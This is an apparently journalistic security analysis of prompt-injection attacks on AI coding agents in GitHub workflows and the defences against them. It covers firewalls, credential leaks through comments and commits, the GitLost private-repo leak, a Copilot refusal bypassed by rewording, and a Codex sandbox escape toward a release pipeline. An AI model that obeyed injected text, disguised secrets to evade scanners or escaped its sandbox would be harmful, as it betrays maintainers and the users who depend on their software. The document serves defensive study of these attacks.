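The firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows combines a proxy, kernel rules and limits on DNS. It puts the agent's container on a private network with the proxy. If a hijacked agent tries to send a token to the attacker's website, kernel rules inside the container redirect the connection to the proxy, even if the program is configured to connect directly. The proxy reads the site's name from the unencrypted opening of the connection and checks it against a list of blocked sites, then a list of allowed ones. The attacker's site is on neither, so the proxy refuses the connection and logs the attempt.

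A second set of kernel rules, on the runner but outside the container, drops any traffic that hasn't gone through the proxy. If the proxy crashes, the agent loses its connection rather than bypassing the filter. Before the agent starts, the set-up also removes the container's ability to change network rules.

These rules apply to the container's network, so they cover the agent, every program it starts and any tool servers running beside it. If the agent launches another container, the rules filter that container's traffic too. GitHub considered isolating the agent in a network namespace, as Claude Code does with its shell commands, but decided against it because tool servers start further processes, and each would have needed its own set-up.

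A DNS lookup can carry data because the program making it chooses the name to look up. The firewall allows lookups only through trusted DNS servers, so the agent can't query one that the attacker runs. It also drops all connections except web traffic and these lookups, so an agent that needs to connect directly to a database or a remote machine won't work without extra rules.

GitHub acknowledges that someone with administrator rights on the runner could delete the outer rules, which would let the agent's traffic escape the filter. GitHub accepts this because such an attacker could already read the job's secrets and change its code. The firewall also covers only one job. An allowlist on Cline's triage job, for example, would not have stopped the npm token from leaving the nightly release job.

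A more important limit is that the proxy normally checks only the site's name. Because the request is encrypted, the proxy can't check which account or page the agent is contacting or what the agent is sending. An optional mode, which GitHub leaves off by default, decrypts the traffic so that a maintainer can allow just one organisation's pages on a site. But this exposes the full content of each request to the proxy and breaks programs that accept only a particular security certificate.

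GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes ready-made groups of domains, such as the package registries for a programming language, that maintainers can add to the list of allowed domains. According to the same source, enforcement depends on which agent the workflow runs. In strict mode, the compiler rejects wildcards, which would allow many related domains at once. GitHub also replaces links to unlisted sites in incoming text, such as issues, before the agent reads it.

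### The gaps in Copilot's firewall

Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's coding agent. When a user assigns it an issue, it works in a GitHub Actions environment and opens a pull request. The agent has a separate firewall, which is on by default and also covers Copilot's code reviews.

The firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub. A recommended list, on by default, also allows package registries for popular programming languages, operating-system packages, container registries, certificate authorities and the sites where Copilot downloads browsers for testing. Administrators can allow a domain and its subdomains, or limit access to a specific URL path and the paths below it. An organisation can set the rules centrally and stop individual repositories from adding their own. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the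 blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer may notice a failed attack.

This firewall covers fewer processes than the one in Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub, it applies only to processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not to MCP servers or the set-up steps that run before the agent begins. A hijacked agent might therefore get data out by using an MCP server to make a request that the firewall would block from the shell. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

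Even a firewall that covered every process would leave GitHub open as a route for stolen credentials. GitHub acknowledged in March 2026 that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in issues, pull requests and comments. Anyone can read these in a public repository, so the attacker, who already uses GitHub to deliver the injection, can also collect the stolen key there.

### Comment and Control

Guan published his tests on April 15, 2026, under the name "Comment and Control", a play on "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers use to direct hacked machines. He found the first flaw himself, in Anthropic's agent, then tested the same kind of attack on other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. His account appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

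| Agent | What it read | What it leaked | Where the secret came out | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The model key and the repository token | A comment on the pull request; the run log | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of an issue | The model key | A comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | A commit in a pull request | $500 |

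Claude Code Security Review is an action that checks pull requests for security flaws. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, placed no limits on Claude's tools and let Claude's process inherit all the job's environment variables. Instructions injected through the title could therefore make Claude use its tools and access credentials. Claude included the credentials in its review as if they were a security finding, and the action posted the review as a comment. The same output appeared in the run log, which Guan considers a stealthier way to get credentials out because maintainers rarely read it.

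An outside contributor can use this attack only if the workflow gets around the fork rule, for example with `pull_request_target`.

The attack on Gemini CLI Action started from an issue, which the fork rule doesn't cover. The researchers added text that imitated a trusted part of the prompt, and the agent posted its own model key as a public comment. Aikido's PromptPwnd research had already covered Gemini CLI and Claude Code, so the attack on Copilot adds the most to earlier work, although Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major vendors' agents.

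In that attack, the attacker wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and further instructions that GitHub's web page doesn't display. Somebody with access to the repository then had to assign the issue to Copilot. A check on who may start the agent wouldn't have helped, because that person was authorised and couldn't see the hidden instructions on the web page.

Copilot had three defences at the later stages, and the attack got past all of them:

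- **Credential filtering:** The harness removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but other processes, including an MCP server, still held them. The agent's shell could inspect those processes.
- **Secret scanning:** GitHub scanned the commit for tokens before Copilot pushed it, but the agent had changed the form of the secrets and the scanner didn't recognise them.
- **The firewall:** Copilot sent the secrets to GitHub in an ordinary commit, which the firewall allows because pushing commits is part of the agent's job.

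A separate view of processes, which Bubblewrap can provide, would probably have stopped this attack at the credential-access stage. The firewall had no comparable fix because it already worked as GitHub had designed it, and blocking the connection to GitHub would have made the agent useless.

The tests are good evidence that these routes from injection to outward action existed. Guan ran the attack on Anthropic's action in a test repository and gives no success rates, so the results don't show how often the models would follow such instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* says vulnerabilities of this kind have already been exploited in the wild, but it doesn't name a project that lost credentials through any of these three agents.

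### How the vendors responded

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. After he confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him in November. It blocked the one command Guan had used to find the credentials and expanded the security advice in its documentation. It also said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

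Guan objects that other commands can do the same thing, and that a security reviewer should have only the tools it needs. He told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle, though he had not attempted a full attack on the repaired version (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). His objection is consistent with the long record of failed command filters. The agent mainly has to read code, so a short list of permitted tools would have excluded the shell.

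Google added warnings to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. According to Guan, the agent kept the same tools. The warnings may make an injection less likely to succeed, but they add no boundary at any later stage of the attack.

GitHub first closed the report on Copilot, saying the problem was known and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the part of Copilot's code that filtered the environment, which showed GitHub had intended to keep these credentials from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. It called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further.

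According to The Next Web, none of the three companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw. Automated tools that warn developers about vulnerable software usually rely on these identifiers. Developers who had pinned an older version of one of the actions might therefore never have learned that they needed to upgrade.

### Approved outside sites

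Attackers can also get data out through allowed destinations other than GitHub. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-54316, Claude Code's web tool automatically approved every page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, including pages an attacker controlled. A hijacked agent could therefore leak data through requests to the site until Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

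Assessments of the flaw's severity differ widely. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists a medium score of 6.0 under CVSS version 4 and a critical score of 9.1 under version 3. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* attributes the 9.1 to the US National Vulnerability Database and gives its own preliminary version 3 score of 5.3. The 9.1 score is based on an easy attack that needs no user action and lets the attacker read and alter data. Red Hat assumes a difficult attack that needs a user's involvement and only exposes data. Red Hat's view of the damage fits the description better, because the flaw gave the attacker a way to send data out and no new way to change anything. But in an unattended pipeline that reads strangers' issues, the attack may not need a user's involvement, so the flaw could be more serious there than Red Hat's score suggests.

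The allowlist entry was too broad. A project may need to download one model from a site where anyone can open an account, but allowing the whole domain also allows every other user's pages. Allowing only the model's path is safer, if the firewall can check paths. Otherwise, the project can download the model before the agent starts and leave the site off the agent's allowlist.

Allowlists can also fail because of bugs in the software that enforces them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that researchers found two ways around the network limits in Claude Code's sandbox. Guan says Anthropic fixed one of them without announcing it.

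Allowlists are still worth having, because many attackers do use their own servers. In *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners*, Kurmi (2026) argues that in the past year's most damaging attacks on GitHub Actions, a compromised workflow or dependency sent secrets through an outbound connection. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, sells a tool that blocks such connections, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But blocking unknown hosts does stop malicious packages that send data to a fixed address, whether or not the pipeline has an agent. An attacker who expects the block and controls an agent with access to GitHub can send the secrets out through GitHub instead.

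### Why secret scanning misses altered secrets

A project that can't block the connection can try to detect the secret in what the agent sends. Secret scanners mainly look for either the exact value of a secret they have been given or a pattern that many credentials share, such as the opening letters of a GitHub token.

GitHub uses both methods on run logs. The runner hides the values of stored secrets that the current job uses, along with credentials that match certain known patterns, including those for GitHub tokens, npm tokens and several kinds of Azure key. A secret that reaches the log some other way, for instance in a file from an earlier job, stays visible unless it matches one of these patterns.

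Both methods compare text, which an agent can easily change. Any reversible change to a key produces a different string from which the attacker can recover the key. The scanner's developers can anticipate some changes. For example, an older version of GitHub's documentation for self-hosted installations says that log redaction also covers common encodings of a secret. But the possible changes are unlimited, and the attacker needs only one that the scanner doesn't reverse. GitHub therefore says that redaction is not guaranteed.

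A looser scanner would catch more altered secrets, but it would also block more harmless text. Source code is full of long strings that look random, such as checksums and commit hashes. A maintainer who gets a false alarm on every other pull request will probably turn the scanner off. Private source code or an unreleased product plan is even harder to catch, because it has no typical format to scan for.

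Scanning works well against accidents, because an agent that commits a configuration file by mistake leaves the password in it undisguised. Scanning can also stop a careless attacker who doesn't disguise the stolen credential, but only where a scanner is in place. In the test on Gemini CLI, the complete, unaltered key appeared in a public comment.

### Which controls close which exits

A project can also prevent strangers from reading the place where the secret would appear, or remove the tool the agent would use to write there.

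| Exit | Egress allowlist | Secret scanning | Closing the public surface | Removing the write tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown host | Blocks it for the processes the firewall covers | Little help, because the request is normally encrypted | No effect | Works only if the agent has neither a web tool nor a shell with network access |
| Approved outside site | No, unless the rule is limited to safe paths | Little help, for the same reason | No effect | Same as for an unknown host |
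| Issue comment | No, because the agent needs GitHub | Catches unaltered secrets if something scans comments | Works in a private repository | Works unless another step posts the agent's answer |
| Commit | No, for the same reason | Catches unaltered secrets | Works in a private repository | Works, but a repair agent can then no longer push its own changes |
| Run log or summary | No, because the runner sends these to GitHub itself | Hides unaltered secrets in logs | Works if the project turns off public summaries and keeps the agent's output out of public logs | No effect on what the harness prints |

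Restricting access is easiest for logs and summaries, because few projects need strangers to read an agent's detailed output. Comments are harder to restrict, because a public project can't hide its issues without shutting out the people who report bugs. Even in a private repository, a leaked key is exposed to every employee or contractor with read access.

Aikido advises maintainers not to give agents write access to issues or pull requests. This would have blocked the route the credentials took in its own test of Gemini CLI, where the agent edited an issue directly. Aikido also suggests restricting GitHub tokens to particular network addresses, so that a thief can't use a stolen token from another machine. Neither measure suits every agent. Copilot, for example, needs somewhere to commit the code it writes.

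Removing the write tool also wouldn't have protected Claude Code Security Review, because Claude only had to return a review, which the action's ordinary code then posted. Any agent whose answer becomes public can leak a secret in it, even if the agent can't write to GitHub and has no network access beyond its model. A separate job that checks the answer before posting it can, like any other scanner, miss a secret that the agent has altered, so keeping the secret where the agent can't read it is more dependable.

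## What happens when the agent can only propose changes?

A hijacked agent that can't steal a credential can still misuse its permission to write, for example by pushing code. Staged writes take that permission away, so the agent can only propose changes for a separate job to apply. GitHub calls these proposed changes safe outputs and recommends them for every agent that writes through GitHub Agentic Workflows. Agentic Workflows left preview on October 28, 2026, and is now available on GitHub's free and paid plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

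Staged writes work well against types of changes the maintainer never meant to allow, but they are much less effective against harmful content in a permitted type of change.

### From a request to a write

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describes how an agent proposes changes. The workflow's author lists the kinds of changes the agent may request, such as adding labels or posting a comment, and the compiler creates a tool for each. The agent's job gets a read-only token. When the agent calls one of the tools, a server in a separate container checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file, but doesn't change anything on GitHub yet.

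After the agent has finished, GitHub's artifact storage, which keeps files that jobs produce, passes the file to a second job. The specification forbids sending requests through environment variables, network connections or shared folders, because artifact storage leaves a record and makes tampering easier to detect. Each request then has to pass these checks in order:

1. It must have the right structure for a permitted type of write.
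2. The number of requests of that type must not exceed the author's limit. If it does, the job rejects the whole batch.
3. The job cleans the text, for example by removing known secrets and links to unapproved sites.
4. The target must be in the workflow's own repository or in one the author has named.
5. Any reference to another item, such as an issue the same run is about to create, must lead to a real one.

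The job calls GitHub only after that, using a token with just the permissions those writes need. A job that creates issues, for instance, can't change pull requests. An author can also run the whole process as a preview, which shows the planned changes without making them.

The checks in the list follow fixed rules, but a project can also have a model screen the agent's output for threats before the second job starts. According to GitHub, this screening looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes, and can block the write. A workflow author can bypass both the checks and the screening by giving the agent direct write permission or adding a custom job, and GitHub warns that the limits on staged writes don't apply in those cases.

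### A labelling agent that tries to push code

Suppose a project uses an agent to label new issues. The only write the workflow's author allows is adding up to two labels from a fixed list to the issue that started the run. An attacker opens an issue that hijacks the agent and tells it to add malicious code to the project's main branch.

The agent edits a file in its copy of the repository and tries to push the change. GitHub rejects the push because the agent's token is read-only. The agent then looks for a tool to push code or open a pull request but finds none, because the server offers tools only for the writes the author has allowed. The edited file is lost when the runner is deleted.

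The attacker might also get a forged push request into the file that the second job reads. That job would reject the request because pushing isn't a permitted type. Even if a bug let the request through, GitHub would reject the push because the job's token can change issues but not code. The attack ends at the outward-action stage, even though the agent followed the attacker's instructions throughout.

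The attacker can still influence which labels the agent chooses. The agent might label a serious security bug as a question, and every check would pass. The damage stays small because the workflow author has fixed both the list of allowed labels and the issue that receives them. GitHub's specification lets an agent choose a different issue only if the workflow author has explicitly allowed any target.

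### When the permitted change is code

A repair agent has to propose code, so its author must allow it to open pull requests. GitHub's example limit of three per run prevents a hijacked agent from flooding maintainers with pointless proposals, but it doesn't prevent a single malicious one. In a case Microsoft observed, the change an agent proposed on a fork of a documentation project would have passed a check on the type and number of proposals.

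Restricting which files the agent may change limits what an attacker can do through it. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the record of a change to the Agentic Workflows code, includes an automated test in which such a restriction blocked a push. A repair agent that can edit only documentation can't alter a build script, though it could still put a malicious link or script in a documentation page.

Proposing code also weakens the separation between agent and token. The component that prepares the commit holds a GitHub token and works in folders the agent can write to, so a hijacked agent may try to disguise which repository a folder belongs to. GitHub lists this threat in its specification and limits it by checking the target repository against the author's list before any push. According to the specification, the agent still controls the content the component pushes, and GitHub relies on branch protection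 and review in the receiving repository to catch malicious code.

### GitLost

Checking the type and number of comments doesn't determine whether their text should be public. In July 2026, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack that used this gap. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how the company's researchers got an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to disclose the contents of a private repository.

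The workflow belonged to a public repository and ran whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which triggered the workflow. In an organisation with such an automation, an outsider could therefore start the agent without having permission to assign issues.

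At the injection stage, the issue contained a plain-English request for the contents of some README files. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot refused the standalone instruction but followed it after the researchers reworded it to look like part of the existing task.

The agent then used its file-reading tool to fetch the README files. It found one in a public repository and one in a private repository, but none in a third, public repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The attack skipped credential access because the workflow had already given the agent the access it needed. For the outward action, the agent requested a comment containing both files, and the comment appeared on the public issue.

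The attack is a working example of the confused deputy problem. The agent posted a comment, a kind of write its author had allowed, without escaping from its container, stealing a token or contacting an unapproved site. No boundary separated private data from a public destination.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a similar, earlier attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. They placed a malicious issue in a public repository and got an agent that used GitHub's MCP server to reveal private information about its user.

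Noma published the workflow run and the issue, which is strong evidence that the attack worked on GitHub's live service. Noma used its own repositories, so the test doesn't show how many organisations had a similar workflow. Levi writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait, but this is true only where a workflow combines broad read access with public comments. Expert Insights attributes the leak mainly to excessive permissions, and also to a model whose refusal the researchers could bypass.

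### GitHub's response and narrower read access

GitHub knew Noma planned to publish. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub didn't respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site, and hadn't added a documentation note that Noma had proposed to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. Forkast reports that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but published no security advisory or public statement and issued no CVE number.

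Ordinary software can restrict which data an agent reads and where that data may go, although nobody can patch the model to resist every injection. The Next Web's claim that the flaw has no fix in code is therefore fair only as a description of the model. On July 12, six days after Levi's post, GitHub merged a change that lets authors opt out of two default protections. One limits the agent to public repositories, and the other takes into account whether it is writing somewhere public. GitLost doesn't appear in the record, and an existing specification for the gateway already defined both protections, so GitHub may have planned them before the disclosure.

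GitHub has since tightened the rules for opting out. In July, the compiler's strict mode rejected a general opt-out but allowed exemptions for individual tool servers. By October, strict mode rejected both, according to GitHub's specification. An author who turns strict mode off can still let private data flow into public places, and gets only a warning.

Narrower read access would have made the same injection harmless. GitHub says an agent's tools can read the current repository and all public ones by default, but need an additional credential to read other private repositories. In a workflow like Noma's, someone therefore has to grant that access deliberately.

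| Read access in a public repository's workflow | What the same injection could publish |
|---|---|
| An added token that covers the organisation's private repositories | Any private file the agent can fetch |
| The same token, with the gateway limited to public repositories | Text that is already public |
| The same token, with the gateway limited to the current repository | Text from that public repository |
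| No added token | Text that is already public |

In the last three cases, the attacker could still hijack the agent and have it post an odd comment, but would learn nothing new.

Some organisations have a good reason to let an agent read several private repositories, such as finding other projects affected by the same bug. They can run that agent in a private repository and have it write only there. A second agent, without private access, can answer the public. This is less convenient, because an employee has to decide which of the first agent's findings to pass on.

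### Scripts that trust the agent's answer

Many projects built their own staged write before GitHub offered one, or still use their own in an ordinary workflow. An agent or a plain model returns an answer, and a later script uses it to change something. An outsider's text can influence that answer, but the script treats it as if the maintainers had written it. Wang and colleagues call this weakness "Prompt-to-Script" and found it in most of the exploitable workflows in their survey.

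One case comes from an example workflow that Google published for its Gemini CLI action. The agent read a batch of issues and returned a list with an issue number and a set of labels for each. A second job, with write permission, checked the labels and applied them, but it didn't check that the issue numbers came from the original batch. An attacker's issue could therefore make the agent return the number of another issue or pull request, and the job would relabel it.

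Some projects use labels as a sign of trust, for example to show that a maintainer has read an issue and approved it for an agent to work on. A forged label could then let an attacker start a more powerful workflow. More than 100 other workflows had adopted Google's example or a close variant by the time the researchers reported the problem. Google has since corrected the example. GitHub's system prevents this mistake by default because a run can write only to the item that started it.

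The other case is more serious, although the model had no tools. GitHub's official template for summarising new issues asked a model for a one-paragraph summary and inserted it directly into a shell script, which posted it as a comment. A manipulated summary could make the shell run part of the text as a command, in a job whose token could write to issues. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary to the script as data.

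A sandbox around the model would not have stopped the attack, because the command ran in a later step outside the sandbox. The attacker got from injection to running code without the model requesting a tool. A staged write therefore requires both separating the agent from the write token and having the job that holds the token treat everything it receives as if the attacker had written it.

How strictly the job can check the agent's answer depends on the kind of answer. Wang and colleagues recommend that scripts accept only values from a fixed list or in a strictly defined format. This works very well for labels, since a script can discard any that aren't on the project's list. A summary or review has to be free text. The script can remove links from the text and prevent it from running as a command, but checking the format won't reveal whether a review is misleading.

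### Judgment manipulation

In judgment manipulation, the attacker wants only a misleading review. Suppose a project uses an agent to review each pull request for security flaws. An attacker submits a pull request that removes a permission check, with a description falsely stating that another component now performs it. The agent accepts this claim and comments that it found no problems.

Isolation has nothing to block here. The agent read only the pull request it was supposed to read, accessed no credentials and contacted no unusual address. It requested one comment, on the right pull request, with no secret or suspicious link in it. The attack is in text the agent has to read, and it works by changing the opinion the agent was asked to give.

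GitHub acknowledges in its specification that a hijacked agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within the author's limits. It suggests monitoring, detection of unusual behaviour and periodic review as remedies. These are more likely to find a pattern of bad reviews than to stop the first one.

Some manipulation looks like a typical injection, such as hackerbot-claw's demand for a comment approving its own pull request. The false description in the example above makes a claim about the code but gives no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands addressed to the agent would miss it. A hurried human reviewer might believe it too. Isbarov and colleagues have shown that judgment manipulation can succeed against agents in live workflows.

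Projects can reduce the harm from a false review by restricting what the agent's opinion can trigger. If every merge requires a maintainer's approval and a set of automated tests, a false review removes one warning, but the attacker still has to get past the other checks. If a script merges any pull request that the agent calls safe, the agent effectively has write access, and the project also has a Prompt-to-Script weakness. Datadog bars workflows from approving pull requests across its organisation, which prevents an agent running in a workflow from supplying an approval that GitHub counts.

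An attacker can also manipulate a triage agent into dismissing a real bug. Someone exploiting a flaw might comment on another person's report of it that the problem is a known duplicate, so that the agent recommends closing the report. Maintainers can reduce this risk by letting the agent label reports but not close them, since a labelled report stays in the list of open reports.

### Human review and a second model

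Maintainers can require a person to approve staged writes before the second job applies them. For Agentic Workflows, GitHub recommends using an environment protection rule, which pauses a job until a designated reviewer approves it. GitHub's servers enforce the pause, so a hijacked agent can't skip it. If threat screening is on, it runs first, so the reviewer sees only output that has passed.

A reviewer might well have stopped GitLost by noticing that a public reply contained text from a private repository, but only if they recognised the text. A README from an unfamiliar project can look like ordinary documentation, and the wording of a comment doesn't show where the agent found the text. A label that the gateway attaches to the data is a more reliable way to identify its source than a reviewer's memory.

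Human approval also takes time, and GitHub's specification argues that it creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. This is largely right for a triage agent, since checking each label takes almost as long as choosing it. The argument is weaker for writes that are rare or irreversible. A maintainer can remove a wrong label in seconds and close a bad pull request before anyone merges it, but can't take back private code that strangers have already copied from a comment.

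Requiring a person to approve the agent's comment does very little against judgment manipulation. The comment looks like a normal favourable review, so the approver can discover that it overlooks a flaw only by examining the code, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. A maintainer who trusts the agent may also read the code less carefully after a favourable review, which can weaken the human check on flawed code before it is merged.

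A second model costs less than a human reviewer and can check every output. It can catch obvious problems, such as a code change unrelated to the issue the agent was asked to fix or an undisguised credential in a comment. Because its task is narrower than the first agent's, it may also flag an instruction that fits naturally into a triage request.

The second model is open to the same kind of attack, because the output it checks may contain text the attacker shaped. If the workflow is public, an attacker can copy it and test an injection against both models in private. If both are the same model, they are also likely to make similar mistakes. Noma's researchers got past Copilot's refusal by trying different wordings, and a second model adds only one more refusal for such an attacker to get around.

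The second model would have to find the flaw that the first one missed to catch a manipulated review. It has a better chance if it receives the code without the contributor's description or the first agent's conclusion, since either could mislead it. But without the description, it would also lack information from honest contributors and would probably raise more false alarms.

Projects also have to decide what happens when the screening itself fails. The record of GitHub's July change describes a case in GitHub's own repository where a workflow had prepared a pull request, but the threat screening produced no result. Because the screening was set to warn rather than block, the system opened the pull request anyway, with a notice that a person had to review it before any further automation. That is acceptable for a proposal that somebody will read before merging, but it would be dangerous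 for a public comment from an agent with access to private code, because the text would already be public when the reviewer saw the warning. For writes like that, it is safer to follow the rule GitHub describes for outside approval systems, where the job that writes never starts if the system refuses or can't be reached.

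## Can a hijacked agent still reach the release pipeline?

Even an agent that can't write to the project's code may be able to leave a file that a more privileged workflow later loads. Starting each job on a fresh machine doesn't prevent this, because workflows in the same repository pass files and text to one another through GitHub's storage. In November 2026, two researchers at the security company Depi described one such attack chain. It began with an issue in OpenAI's repository for Codex and could have ended, they said, with a malicious version of Codex on npm.

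### What separate workflows share

When a job on a GitHub-hosted runner ends, GitHub deletes the machine, which stops any program the attacker started there. Anything the job saved to GitHub remains, and some of it can affect a release.

| What workflows share | Normal use | How a hijacked agent could affect a release |
|---|---|---|
| Caches | Reusing files that rarely change, such as downloaded libraries | The release job loads a file that the agent's job saved |
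| Build artifacts | Keeping what a job produced, such as a finished program | The release job publishes a program that the agent's job altered |
| Repository files | Source code, build scripts and agent instruction files | The release job builds a commit that contains the agent's change |
| Issue and comment text | Discussion of bugs and changes | An agent with more permissions follows instructions in a comment |
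| Repository-wide secrets | Giving several workflows access to the same service | The attacker steals a key from one workflow and uses it to publish |

GitHub's *Caching dependencies to speed up workflows* distinguishes caches, which save jobs from fetching the same files again, from artifacts, which keep a job's results after the run. Maintainers can easily overlook a cache because, according to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, the standard actions that install tools for npm, Python and other languages need very little configuration to save and restore one. Two workflows may therefore share a cache without anyone intending to connect them.

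Steps and jobs also pass short values to one another, such as a list of labels. When Wang and colleagues switched off the part of their program that follows data across these connections, it found only 89 of the 496 exploitable workflows in their survey. A reviewer who checks each step separately would probably miss most of these cases too.

A hijacked triage agent can also spread the attack by posting instructions in a comment, which a second agent may later read. Because the comment appears under the name of the project's own bot, a caller check that trusts this bot won't stop the second agent from starting.

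### Which runs can read which caches

GitHub separates caches by branch. A run can restore caches from its own branch and the default branch, and a pull request run can also restore caches from the pull request's target branch. A run can't restore caches from a sibling branch or a different tag. If a pull request run saves a cache, only later runs of the same pull request can restore it.

These rules protect releases fairly well against code in a fork, because anything that code caches stays with its pull request. They offered much less protection against an agent that reads issues. An issue doesn't belong to any branch, so GitHub runs the agent's workflow on the default branch. Until June 2026, that run could save to the default branch's cache, and runs on every other branch and tag can read that cache. GitHub notes that workflows using `pull_request_target` have access to the same cache.

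Cline's triage job could affect a nightly release even though its restricted repository token couldn't push code, because every run also automatically receives a separate credential for the cache, whatever permissions the workflow's author has set. GitHub explained this in a community post asking for comments on a new design, and the post specifically mentions runs by AI agents that may process untrusted input.

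GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises maintainers to treat restored files as untrusted input. It also warns them not to cache secrets, because a pull request from a fork may be able to read them.

On June 26, 2026, GitHub closed the most direct route from an outsider's issue to a trusted workflow. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a run can now read the default branch's cache but not write to it if someone who isn't a collaborator can trigger the event and the run uses the default branch's code and cache. If such a run tries to save a cache, the job logs a warning and continues. Projects can still fill the cache from another workflow, such as one that runs after each push.

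GitHub enforces this limit through the cache credential, so an attacker who escapes the agent's sandbox and steals the credential still can't use it to write to the default branch's cache.

However, the rule depends on the event that starts a run, not on what the agent reads. Scheduled runs can still write to the default branch's cache, and some projects use a scheduled agent to triage strangers' issues in batches. Maintainers should restrict such an agent's cache access separately. Since September, they have been able to do this with the `cache-mode` setting, which GitHub says applies to a whole workflow or a single job. The design GitHub proposed offered three levels: write, read and none. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) links the setting to recent compromises in which attackers planted files in a cache for a trusted workflow to load.

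### From a Codex issue to the npm package

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's two-job workflow for labelling Codex issues as their main example in May 2026, and had reported it to OpenAI. They list maintainers' responses for 26 cases, 21 of which were fixed by the time they published, but they list OpenAI's only as "acknowledged".

Their study left out sandbox escapes and attacks through caches, so it didn't examine whether an attacker could get from the labelling job to a release. Depi investigated that question after its scanning product flagged the workflow. Some of Depi's customers had seen the finding and assumed it was a false alarm.

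Worty and Madder (2026) published *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* on November 11. A Russian news report, *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), describes the stages of the exploit chain and how far the researchers tested them.

Anyone could trigger the job because OpenAI had switched off the caller check in its own action. The issue's title and body went straight into the prompt, and in Depi's tests an injection there made Codex run shell commands. The researchers then escaped the agent's sandbox and read the job's repository token and cache credential from the memory of the runner's software. Neither was in the agent's environment, but both were on the same machine because the runner needs them to manage the job.

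To move beyond the labelling job, the attacker would have used the cache to get a malicious file into a build workflow with more permissions. The workflow would have run the file during its tests. The attacker then planned to exploit the project's release process, with the help of a routine action by a maintainer, to obtain an identity token that npm would accept as OpenAI's. The attack didn't need a stored npm token.

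OpenAI's action has the strictest defaults of the three big vendors' actions, and the agent ran in a separate job from the script that applied the labels. But both jobs shared a cache with the rest of the repository, and the sandbox was the only barrier between the agent and the cache credential.

### How much of the chain Depi tested

Worty and Madder write that the flaw gave them control of the publishing pipeline for OpenAI's official package, and stress that this was the real package, not a demonstration. Elsewhere in the post they call the chain a "potential path" to compromising it, which fits the evidence better. According to Antipov, Depi ran commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and did not confirm the release of a malicious version.

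| Stage | What Depi showed | Does it carry over to OpenAI's repository? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and injection | Worked in a test environment | Very likely, because anyone could start the public workflow |
| Tool use | Codex ran shell commands | Likely |
| Credential access | Researchers escaped the sandbox and read two tokens | Uncertain, because OpenAI's workflow used a stricter sandbox mode |
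| Spread to other workflows | Described as the next step | Uncertain, because of GitHub's June limit on caches |
| Release | No malicious version published | Unproven |

Depi tested its escape in a sandbox mode that lets Codex write to the project's folder, while OpenAI's public workflow allowed Codex only to read. The escape may have worked in both modes, but Antipov doesn't report testing it in read-only mode.

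GitHub's new cache rule is a second reason for doubt. Anyone can trigger the labelling run by opening an issue, so after June 26 it should have received a cache credential that couldn't write to the default branch's cache. Before that date, the route from the labelling job to the build workflow was much more plausible. Antipov concludes that the cache stage depends on each workflow's permissions.

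Depi's work is strong evidence that a stranger could take over an agent in a set-up like OpenAI's by filing an issue, and that a sandbox can fail when it is on the same machine as valuable credentials. The evidence that Depi could have published a new version of Codex is much weaker. Antipov found no confirmation that the official package was ever infected, and Codex users don't need to install a fix.

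Depi reported the chain through Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for security research. OpenAI initially paid $1,000 and had not finished assessing the report by mid-November. The chain has no CVE number.

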